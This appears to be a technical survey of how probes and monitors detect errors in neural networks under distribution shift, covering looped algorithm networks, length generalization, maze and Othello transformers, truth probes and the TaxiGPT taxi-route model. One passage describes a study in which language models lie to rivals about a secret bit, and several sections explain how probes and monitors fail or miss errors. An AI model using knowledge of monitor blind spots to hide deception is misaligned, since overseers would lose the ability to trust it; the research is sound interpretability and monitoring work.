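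A monitor can't detect a loss of resolution from attention entropy. At zero temperature, entropy is zero whenever one item scores strictly higher than the rest, whether or not that item is correct. A monitor could instead measure the score margin, the gap between the two highest scores, but Mohsenvand did not test this. It would probably work poorly on large sets, where many items have almost equal priorities and the margin is small for both right and wrong answers. A threshold as large as the offsets would flag most of these sets, including many that the network gets right.

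A better check might be to change the input in a way that should not affect the answer. Mohsenvand did this to test a theorem, replacing the numbers in test inputs with others that leave the correct answer unchanged. On a shortest-path task, a network that encodes the numbers in its activations changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers. If only one answer is correct, each changed answer means the network was wrong at least once. Networks that use the numbers only to make yes-or-no comparisons changed none of about 5.3 million answers. The check needs no answer key, but it would miss any error that stays the same when the input changes.

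### Carried error

Carried error is a risk for looped networks such as the maze solvers described earlier. Mohsenvand studied it on CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms. Networks train on inputs of at most 16 items, such as the nodes of a graph, and the test inputs have 64. The best language models can handle inputs of this size when they write out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, answered 63 of 64 sampled questions correctly.

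One of Mohsenvand's looped networks, the general block, passes real-valued activations from one loop to the next. It averaged 97.04% across the thirty tasks but only 72.97% on depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path as far as possible before backing up. The network must output each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it.

Mohsenvand measured the score of the correct parent minus the highest score of any other candidate. This margin was about 15 near the depths seen in training. Deeper in the search, it fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network predicted the wrong parent wherever the margin was negative.

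Another network, the cold block, discards its state after each loop and rebuilds it from the input and a set of yes-or-no comparisons. It identified every parent correctly on graphs of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. The two networks also differ in how they handle the order of the nodes, so rebuilding the state does not account for all of the improvement. In a version that rebuilds its state but encodes node order as numbers, the margin fell only from 10.0 near the start of the search to 9.1 at depth 63. Rebuilding the state seems to keep the margin from shrinking much, though this version still made mistakes at 128 nodes.

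A monitor in real use would not have access to the correct parent, so it could only compare the scores of the top two candidates. As the correct parent's lead shrinks, those scores become nearly equal and the network's confidence should drop, so the first errors may be detectable. This is an inference, since Mohsenvand reports the margins but does not use them as an alarm. If a wrong parent later gains a large lead, the gap between the top two will look normal again.

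Drift, the change in the state that the residual measures, is another possible signal. Mohsenvand's results on road maps suggest that it can be misleading. For each town, the network had to name the previous town on the shortest route from a starting point. The farthest town on the larger map was 63 roads from the starting point, compared with at most 15 in training. The table covers three trained copies of the general block.

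| Map | Loop | Change in the state per loop | Parents named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 towns | 16 | About 8% | 100% |
| 250 towns | 80 | 1.4–1.7% | 10.8%, 23.2% and 54.0% |

An alarm that fires when the state changes quickly would reject the correct answers and accept the mostly wrong ones. The comparison is not controlled, because the loop numbers differ, but it agrees with the maze results. On the larger map, the copies had earlier named 53.6%, 62.0% and 89.2% of the parents correctly, then got worse as they continued.

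*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) comes closer to a tested way to detect drift. It collects several attempts by a language model at the same problem, some correct and some not, and looks for directions in which the outputs of attention heads move during wrong attempts. A score based on closeness to these directions detected wrong attempts well. Comparing attempts at the same problem prevents the score from succeeding merely by recognising hard problems. The paper does not show whether the directions still work on problems larger than those used to find them.

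### Remembering a bit and keeping a running total

A board position is a state that each move updates, so tracking a long game requires many correct updates. Researchers study this ability with much simpler tasks. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced the flip-flop task, in which the network has to remember a single bit. The input consists of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a 0 or 1. After a read instruction, the network must give the bit that followed the most recent write. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r", for example, the answer is 0.

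Liu and colleagues kept the input length fixed at 512 symbols and changed the mix of instructions. In training, 80% were ignore instructions, and the most recent write was about ten instructions back on average. The sparse test strings had 98% ignore instructions, with the last write about a hundred back, and the dense strings had 10%, with the last write about two back.

Transformers that seemed perfect on ordinary strings made occasional errors on both kinds of test string. Their error rate varied between training runs and even between stages of the same run. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory after each symbol, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

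In dense strings the last write is close, so distance can't explain the errors. A more likely cause is that the last write competes with about four and a half times as many other writes as in training. Including rare strings in training helped most, and left no detectable errors in 6 of 25 runs.

Liu and colleagues also tried penalising spread-out attention during training. This cut errors by about a factor of ten but never eliminated them. Some of the sharpened heads put nearly all their weight on the wrong write. In one small model, a head kept selecting an early write instead of the latest one. An alarm triggered by high attention entropy would miss this error, because a head can have low entropy while attending to the wrong item. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes the same caveat about its own entropy measurements.

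Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained networks to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number m, a task in which the answer depends on every number. They trained the networks on lists of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers and tested them on lists twice as long. Some networks learned from the final answer alone. Others also learned from the running total, either written out after the whole list or given alongside each number.

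| Training signal | Transformers at twice the length | Recurrent networks at twice the length |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Near chance | Mixed, from chance to perfect |
| Running totals after the list | Near chance | Mostly near chance |
| Running total beside each number | Near chance | Perfect in most settings |

Many of the transformers trained to write out the running totals learned the task at the training lengths but still scored near chance on lists twice as long. This is stronger evidence than the failure of the transformers trained on final answers alone, because many of those had not learned the task even at the training lengths.

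Dispersion is unlikely to be the main cause, because the failure appears even when the lists grow only from 5 numbers to 10. With Δ/T = 5, the correct item among ten would still get 94% of the weight. Part of the cause may be that the transformers follow GPT-2, an early language model, in learning a separate vector for each input position. The vectors for positions beyond the training length are never trained.

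Ebrahimi and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on how much training data the networks needed. They divided the total number of examples needed to train a separate network for each length by the number needed to train one network on all lengths. A ratio above 1 means learning one length helps with the others. For transformers writing out running totals with m = 5, the ratio was 0.28, so training one network on all lengths took more than three times as many examples. This suggests transformers learn a separate method for each length, so they have none for lengths they have not seen. The networks with high ratios were also the ones that worked on longer lists.

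A monitor for this failure could use a probe to read the running total after each number and check whether it follows from the previous total. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this. The monitor could raise false alarms, because a transformer may reach the right answer without computing every running total. It could also accept wrong totals, because a network that makes one mistake and then updates correctly will look consistent from that point on.

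Transformers do not always fail so abruptly. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a small transformer that tracks a hidden state from noisy observations, a task for which the correct uncertainty can be calculated exactly. After training on sequences of 20 observations, the transformer's uncertainty was almost exactly right at that length and became gradually less accurate up to 50, with no jump at 20. A likely reason for the difference is that old observations matter less as the hidden state changes, whereas a running total depends equally on every number. Monitoring for a sudden change at the training length would not detect this gradual decline.

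### How long the training inputs need to be

If a network fails on long inputs, one option is to train it on longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate how long is enough for transformers that store numbers with limited precision and have no positional encodings (signals that mark each item's place in the input). They prove that if two such networks give the same outputs on every input up to a certain length C, they also do so on every longer input. A network that matches the correct rule up to length C therefore matches it at every length.

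Short training inputs may not be enough to identify the correct rule. Suppose one network outputs 1 once a string has switched between the letters *a* and *b* at least 14 times, while another always outputs 0. Fourteen switches require 15 letters, so the networks behave identically on every string of up to 14 letters. No amount of training data in that range can show which rule is correct.

Training strings just over the threshold are not much better, because very few of them reveal the difference. Henry and colleagues show that, with high probability, the error rate on longer strings is at most

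constant / (N × a)

where N is the number of training strings and a is a lower bound on the share of strings long and varied enough to be informative. For an alphabet of s letters and training strings of length K, a is the chance of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with probability 1/s.

With two letters and C = 15, a is 1 in 32,768 for strings of 15 letters and 57% for strings of 30, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of almost 19,000. Once most strings are informative, making them longer adds little, and it is better to add more strings. Henry and colleagues tested networks on strings five times longer than those in training and also found that a few long strings could be more useful than many short ones with the same total number of letters.

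The guarantee is impractical for most real networks. For a network with eight layers and 60 possible symbols, like Othello-GPT, the formula puts C in the billions at least. A network may still work on long inputs after training on much shorter ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) instead replaces each long input with a short one on which the networks being compared behave almost the same. If the allowed difference is proportional to ε, the short input needs on the order of 1/ε² tokens, so halving the difference requires training inputs about four times as long.

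## Checking whether the model still represents the correct state

The probes and interventions that revealed the board inside Othello-GPT can help show whether a transformer that gives a wrong path through a large maze recorded the maze wrongly or planned badly. A tester has to apply them on both sides of the shift:

1. Fit a probe on inputs of training size and measure its accuracy on other inputs of that size.
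2. Freeze the probe and apply it to the shifted inputs, such as mazes with more connections.
3. Fit a new probe of the same kind on some of the shifted inputs and test it on the rest.
4. Edit the state that the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Intervention | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Changes the answer as expected | The model has the state and uses it, so the fault lies in a later step |
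| Fails | Works | Needs the refitted probe's directions | The code has moved: the activations still contain the state but arrange it differently |
| Fails | Fails | No known direction to edit | The state is lost, or the model holds it in a form or place the probe cannot read |
| Works | Works | Has no effect | The readable state does not drive the behaviour, or the edit missed the part that does |

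A robot-control model called Pi0 gives an example of a code that moved. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained it on ten tasks in sequence. It still performed the early tasks well in the original scenes, but it often failed completely when the team changed things like the lighting, the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Their probes predicted where the robot's gripper was and where the object it was handling was. They scored them with R²:

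R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. For the object's position, the frozen probe had a median score of −1.32 at one point in the model and −3.33 at another. Refitted probes recovered part of the loss in most cases, so the model still held much of the information. The study covers a single training run and has no interventions, so it does not show that the change in encoding caused the robot's failures.

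*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that further training, rather than new inputs, caused models to lose state information or encode it differently. Under one training method, even newly fitted probes lost accuracy, which means the information itself was gone. In nine other cases, the old probe failed, but a linear conversion from the new activations to the old ones restored its accuracy. Fitting that conversion requires activations for the same input from before and after the change. This is hard to do for larger mazes, because a 7×7 maze has no 5×5 counterpart.

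### What a probe score can and cannot show

A falling probe score doesn't always mean that the model has lost something. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. When the studies became noisier, a probe's R² for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best score that anyone could get from the full input, which Garg calls the ceiling, had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. The floor, which is the best score from a simple part of the input, rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The useful measure is how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

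share = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

This was 0.78 before the shift and 0.82 after. The data had become less informative, and the model was extracting about as much from it as before.

In mazes and board games the input determines the state exactly, so the ceiling is 1 at every size and can't explain a drop in accuracy. The floor still matters, and Garg calculated one for Othello from a method that knows who placed each disc but ignores all captures. This method gets 80% of squares right, while the linear probe for black, white and empty gets only 74%, so that probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks captures. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the linear probe reaches 99% against a floor of 81%, which is strong evidence. A tester should recalculate the floor for the shifted inputs, because ignoring captures will probably cause more errors in positions where more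 discs have changed colour.

Refitting can also mislead. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave language models a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the secret bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be detecting either. With one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the secret bit in conversations with a rival. A frozen probe fitted with another wording scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly on conversations with an ally, so the usual check would not have shown which to trust.

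Fitting the probe on examples where the two labels differ solves this problem. When Jayabahu included conversations with rivals, probes could read the bit perfectly even in a model that had learned to lie to every rival. Maze probes face a similar problem, because every connection on the correct path is also open. Using several starts and targets for each maze would help separate "this passage is open" from "this passage is on the path".

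### Two maze transformers

Ivanitskiy and Spies led two studies of transformers that receive mazes as text. The text lists the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then gives the start, the target and the path. In one study, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), they and their colleagues fitted a linear probe for each possible wall, using only the activations at the token that marks the start of the path. Together, the probes could reconstruct the whole maze.

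Even when probes could read the maze from a model, the model's path was not always legal. On 6×6 mazes without loops, the best model reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths respected the walls, so at least 15% reached the target by passing through a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left causal tests for future work, and attempts to steer such models by editing the probes' directions had little success.

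*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies two models, called Stan and Terry. Stan learns its position vectors, as GPT-2 does, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

Both models trained on fully connected 5×5 mazes and sparsely connected 6×6 mazes, placed inside a 7×7 grid, so they saw the token for every square of the grid in training. A 7×7 maze would therefore contain no unfamiliar tokens, but it would contain more connections. A fully connected maze without loops has 24 connections at 5×5 and 48 at 7×7.

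Each connection takes up four tokens: a square, a connecting symbol, the neighbouring square and a semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's collect the connection at its semicolon by attending one and three tokens back, to the two squares. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads attends mostly to "black" squares and another to "white" ones. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each of these heads can pick up one end of the connection.

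Spies and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer and looked for features that showed whether a given connection was present. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan represented each connection with two features, a general one shared by all connections and one specific to that connection. A single probe direction would mix the two, so editing along it would also disturb the general feature. This may be why earlier edits failed even though the probes worked.

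To test whether the heads produce these features, the team replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average output on mazes without that connection. The matching features changed, and in Stan the effect followed the same chessboard division.

### Why Stan fails on longer mazes

Stan fails on mazes with more connections than it saw in training. Of the transformers that Spies and colleagues trained, only those with rotary encoding could handle such mazes at all.

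The failure could come from reading the list or from planning a route through a more complicated maze. Adding a connection as text changes both, because it makes the maze more complicated and also lengthens the list by four tokens, shifting everything after it. Spies and colleagues avoided this by switching on the connection's feature inside the model, which leaves the text unchanged. They set the feature to its highest observed value at every semicolon, because the new connection had no semicolon of its own. They counted an edit as successful if the model then behaved as though the connection existed, and they included only mazes that the model had solved before the edit.

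This worked in 35% of cases for Stan. Its later layers can therefore sometimes use more connections than any training maze contained, even though Stan fails when the same connections are given as text. So at least part of the failure comes from how Stan reads long inputs.

Stan's attention heads show one way it misreads a maze. In a 6×6 example, they attended to the correct squares up to position 100 in the text. After that, they attended to the previous connection's squares, five and seven tokens back. The list for a fully connected 5×5 maze ends at about position 96, so the change comes close to the last position where Stan would have seen semicolons in training.

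If the heads always shifted by one connection, the record would contain one connection twice and omit only the last one in the list. That would affect only the paths that need the last connection, so something else probably fails too. A longer list also moves the start, the target and the path into later positions, where Stan may have had less training.

This kind of shift would be hard to detect with a probe. At each late semicolon, a frozen probe would probably output the previous connection, which would look plausible because that connection is in the maze. A refitted probe might also fail to find the right connection there. Researchers who checked only the expected semicolon could then conclude that the model had lost the information, even though it would be present one semicolon later.

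The edits leave several questions open:

- Planning may still be part of the problem, since 65% of the edits failed. The edits themselves may also have been at fault, because their success depended on how strongly the team activated the feature.
- In a fully connected maze without loops, any added connection creates a loop, which neither model saw in training. Some failures may come from the loop and not from the number of connections.
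- Adding one connection doesn't show that Stan could plan with the 48 connections of a full 7×7 maze.
- The opposite test, removing a connection, tells us nothing about Stan. It has to start from a maze that contains the extra connection, and Stan already fails on those.

Even a successful edit may not show how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. To test the consequences, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. They then used a standard method to find edits that would switch the model's answer between "he" and "she". For the more visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successful edits got most of their effect from the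 added pathways.

Measuring how far the edited activations lay from natural ones did not reveal these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successful edits that relied on unusual activity in individual units, so the problem may often be rare. Stan's edits were less extreme because they used feature values from real mazes, but placing a connection at every semicolon is still unnatural. The 35% result shows what Stan's later layers can do with such a record, but they might behave differently on a long maze that the early layers had read correctly.

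### Readable information that the answer does not need

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) show in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* how a probe can fail while the model keeps working. They trained small transformers on balanced brackets, such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so the model has to find that bracket. The depth is the number of open brackets, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in ([{}]).

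A linear probe for depth had an R² of 0.44 on ordinary strings, but its R² fell to −2.20 when it was fitted on strings of at most 64 symbols and tested on strings of at least 128. The model's accuracy on brackets far from their partners stayed at 99.4% or higher, so almost every alarm based on this probe would have been false. The longer strings were familiar to the model, which had trained on strings of up to 512 symbols, but they were outside the range on which the probe was fitted.

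Interventions showed that the final answer did not depend on the depth that the probe read. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the activations h by subtracting the part of h that lies along them:

h′ = h − Ph

Here P is the matrix that picks out that part. On harder versions of the task, removing depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from the position where the model must close a bracket to the matching open bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. Attention to the correct bracket also stayed near-perfect on longer and deeper strings, so it is a much better signal than the depth probe for this task.

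The information the probes found seems to help the model find the correct bracket, but it is not needed afterwards. Attention scores come from comparing two vectors, called a query and a key. When the team removed the probes' directions from those vectors, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. An intervention that has no effect therefore rules out a role only at the point where the tester made the edit.

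### Truth probes and unfamiliar wording

Researchers also try to read from a language model's internal states whether a statement is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well the internal representations of ten models separate true statements from false ones when the wording changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into an unusual order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They refitted their probes for each change, so the results reflect the models' representations rather than how well an old probe transfers.

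One study measured how unfamiliar the wording was by its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to the model. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for simple statements, and this fell as perplexity rose. The decline appeared on all four datasets and with both linear and more complex probes, but its size varied greatly, with a slope of −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. The decline was no less steep for questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, so a correct answer to the original question does not indicate a robust representation.

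These results are consistent with the model losing the state or with the probes being unable to read it. Part of the drop may also come from the text itself, because enough typos can hide the name or number that makes a statement true. In Garg's terms, this may have lowered the ceiling. Translation also made the probes perform worse without noticeably raising perplexity, so a monitor that used perplexity to decide when to distrust a probe would miss this failure.

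Negation, which turns a true statement into a false one, had little effect on Haller and colleagues' refitted complex probe, but frozen probes can fail badly on it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes on simple statements and applied them to negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC was about 0, so they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. A monitor based on such a probe would flag true negated statements and miss false ones. Reversing the probe's scores would fix this but make it wrong on simple statements. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds, although the early and middle layers looked equally good on simple statements alone.

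Similar failures appear with other shifts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statement, while a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They transferred poorly between datasets, especially for long answers, but still worked when fitted on each dataset separately, as would be expected if the model still represents the information but encodes it differently in each dataset.

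The way a model represents something can change even within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe that separates factual from non-factual answers. They then gave the model a scripted conversation about whether it was conscious. By the end, the probe's scores had reversed for questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. Someone who checked the probe only with science questions would have concluded that it still worked.

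Some frozen probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a language model mixes up which items in its input belong together. Without refitting, the probes still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, whether the change was to the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering information. When two of these changed at once, the probes were still better on five of the six models.

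Better probe design can help with longer inputs too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared probes for Google's Gemini models. A probe trained on long inputs had an error rate of 2.38% but cost 22 times as much to train as one that used short inputs. A redesigned probe trained only on short inputs had an error rate of 2.53%.

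## Sorting errors by cause: a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Two research teams studied the same trained network, TaxiGPT, and disagree about why it sometimes sends a taxi down streets that do not exist. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained it, concluded in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that it had never learned a coherent map of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside it and attributed most of the errors to the model losing track of the taxi's position. A monitor would have to detect different things in each case. A faulty map would cause errors at particular intersections, whereas losing track of the position could cause errors anywhere, but mostly under conditions that weaken the model's record of it.

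### The case for an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each street labelled by compass direction. Each ride is a line of text that lists the origin, destination, turns and an end marker. The team trained models on shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, and 91 million random walks. The random-walk model is called TaxiGPT.

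The top prediction of all three models was almost always a legal turn, but a model can predict legal moves with very little knowledge. In a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, a move is legal unless the column is full. A model that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The team therefore designed two tests that cover longer sequences of steps. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. The team sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the model passed only if it also gave every step in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The distinction test uses two different situations and checks whether the model recognises continuations that are legal in one but not the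 other.

They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The last two columns show the share of rides that were still valid.

| Training routes | Top turn legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
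| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

A model can pass the compression test. Othello-GPT scored 0.98, while a version trained on championship games scored 0.

Finally, the team tried to draw the map implied by TaxiGPT's output. They had the model generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm kept every real street that the rides used. Where a ride made an illegal turn, the algorithm added whichever street let the rest of the ride continue for longest. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, the team randomly changed directions in correct rides to match TaxiGPT's error rate. The map from these rides was much closer to the real one.

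The control shows that TaxiGPT's errors follow a pattern, but it doesn't show that the model's internal map is wrong, because errors about the taxi's position could also follow a pattern. The algorithm treats the taxi's position as known and adds a street to explain each illegal turn, so it turns any position error into a map error.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later suggested, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), how a model could choose legal moves without knowing the full state. They trained sequence models on Othello and on movement along a short line, then retrained them on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the state. The models tended to treat different states alike if the same next moves were legal in both. When they retrained Othello models to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves. They did not test TaxiGPT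 this way.

### The case for an accurate map

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the taxi's position in the random-walk model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. They then took the taxi to be at the intersection whose direction best matched the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, on rides they had not used to find the directions.

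They then tested whether the model uses these directions. They placed the taxi one turn from its goal and edited its position to another intersection, from which a different turn led to the goal. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

To test whether the model had also learned the streets between intersections, the team fitted a linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a turn would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections left out of the fitting. The model's own output layer could recover the exact set of legal turns from 99.4% of the intersection directions.

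The teams' results largely agree for the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and the street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. The 91% probe accuracy in the first table had overstated the shortest-route model's knowledge. In a separate experiment on that model, a trained probe read the position more accurately than the averaged directions did but was less effective for moving the taxi. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* reports a similar effect of training data. Random exploration produced a map-like code, while models trained to reach goals still depended on the sequence of past directions.

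### How overlapping locations cause errors

TaxiGPT has 1,600 activations per layer at each point in the text, but it has to represent thousands of intersections. Beckmann and colleagues found 4,516 directions for intersections, too many to all be at right angles to each other. The directions are packed more tightly than necessary, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions, and each is on average 48° from the closest other direction. Storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap, is called superposition.

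When one feature's direction is active, features with overlapping directions look partly active too. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that a network has to correct for this interference if it computes with overlapping features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that interference can also help, because features that usually occur together can reinforce one another. They note that the interference no longer fits the data perfectly when correlations in the test data differ from those in training.

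Let v be the model's activations minus their overall average, and u_T the direction of the true intersection, scaled to length 1. Beckmann and colleagues call the strength of the true location the write:

w = v · u_T

The activations also contain a remainder r, at right angles to u_T. The score of another intersection n is then

v · u_n = w cos θ_n + r · u_n

where θ_n is the angle between the two directions. The wrong intersection gets the higher score when

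r · u_n > w(1 − cos θ_n)

A wrong intersection can win because the write is weak, because the remainder happens to point toward it, or because its direction is close to the true intersection's. In the model's worst errors, the median write was 171 and the median cosine was 0.08, so a remainder of about 157 would be enough. With a write of 509, the level the team restored weak writes to, the remainder would have to be about 468.

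The team measured noise as the typical size of the scores across a fixed sample of 96 intersections. Noise grew as rides got longer. The write was weaker when the goal was farther away, when the model assigned the route a low probability, and at intersections whose directions overlapped with many others. The effect of overlap fits the argument in *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) that some errors in language models can be predicted from the angles between the features involved.

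Distance from the goal matters because destinations were much farther away in the test rides than in training. The median distance from origin to destination was 9 turns in training and 32 in the random pairs that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map, a set-up that Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. The write weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its goal. This was true of only 0.1% of training positions but 5.4% of stress-test positions. To check that distance itself played a part, Beckmann and colleagues changed only the destination in 800 partly completed rides. Moving it from nearby to far away weakened the write in 86.5% of them, although this also changed how likely the route was.

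In the stress test, the taxi reached its goal on 81% of pairs, and its location could be decoded with 99% accuracy, yet 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. Both can be true because a ride has many steps and the errors cluster. In a sample of 1,500 rides, a wrong intersection scored highest on 1.52% of steps, or about one in 66. Positions late in a ride but far from the goal made up 5.4% of all positions and produced 57.4% of the illegal turns. A tester who looked only at average decoding accuracy would miss this clustering.

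### Causes of 1,681 illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal turns by applying rules in order. They first set aside low-probability draws, where the model gave illegal turns less than 0.1% probability in total but random sampling picked one anyway. They then separated out cases with an active "give-up" feature, a direction that makes the model more likely to end the ride. They sorted the rest by which intersection was most active.

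The table also gives the causes of errors in two other sets of rides. In the detour rides, an adversary replaced the model's choice 75% of the time. The other set, in the last column, consists of continuations from the compression test.

| Cause | What the activations showed | Stress test | Detours | Compression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | A wrong intersection on top, with little or no overlap with the true one | 28.7% | 49.0% | 39.4% |
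| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection on top, overlapping with the true one | 24.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% |
| Silent slip | The true intersection on top, but others also active | 23.9% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
| Give-up | The give-up feature active, with high noise | 16.2% | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| Low-probability draw | Almost no probability on illegal turns | 6.0% | – | – |

The remaining 0.5% of stress-test cases did not fit any category. In the detour test, the model always takes its top choice when the adversary doesn't intervene, so an unlucky random draw can't cause an error.

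In the stress test, full corruption and fatal slips together account for 53.4% of illegal turns. Both are cases of a wrong state, the first of the three faults described at the start. The true share of wrong-state errors may be higher, because a wrong intersection could also have ranked first in some of the give-up cases and unlucky draws.

The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of choice. Full corruption and fatal slips differ only in whether the cosine between the two directions is above 0.2. The rule for silent slips is also easy to satisfy, because the illegal turn only has to be legal at one or more of the 12 most active wrong intersections. A random intersection allows the turn 32% of the time, so 12 independent random ones would include a match 99% of the time. Removing the wrong intersections gives better evidence that they cause silent slips.

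### What the repairs show

The team edited the activations just before each illegal turn and measured how much of the probability on illegal turns disappeared.

| Cause | Remove the strongest wrong location | Remove all position noise | Strengthen the true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 34% | 63% | 75% |
| Fatal slip | 55% | 80% | 56% |

Removing one wrong intersection helps less under full corruption, as expected if the whole record of the position has broken down. Removing the noise eliminated 74% of the illegal probability in give-up cases and 90% in silent slips.

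The team also caused the failure deliberately. When they weakened the write and added noise in states where the model had the right location, it began to make illegal turns. In another experiment, they strengthened a wrong intersection in 400 normal states. At the highest strength, the model's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and every one of these turns would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Random edits of the same strength led to illegal turns in up to 12% of cases.

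These experiments are strong evidence that position errors cause illegal turns. The team then reinforced the true location after every turn and repeated all three tests to see how much of the overall failure position errors explain.

| Test | Normal score | With the true location reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
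| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The explanation works best for the stress test. Most failures in the other two tests remained even with the edit. The edit may have been too weak to restore the position fully, or these tests may also expose other problems.

The detour results show that the shift builds up gradually. A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the write or raise the noise. But the adversary's turns usually led away from the goal, and after 60 turns the taxi was typically still about 30 turns from its destination. Of 10,000 such rides, 25.6% included an illegal turn and another 10.7% stopped in the wrong place.

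Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model correctly identified the shared intersection where the two routes ended. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When the team kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the furthest.

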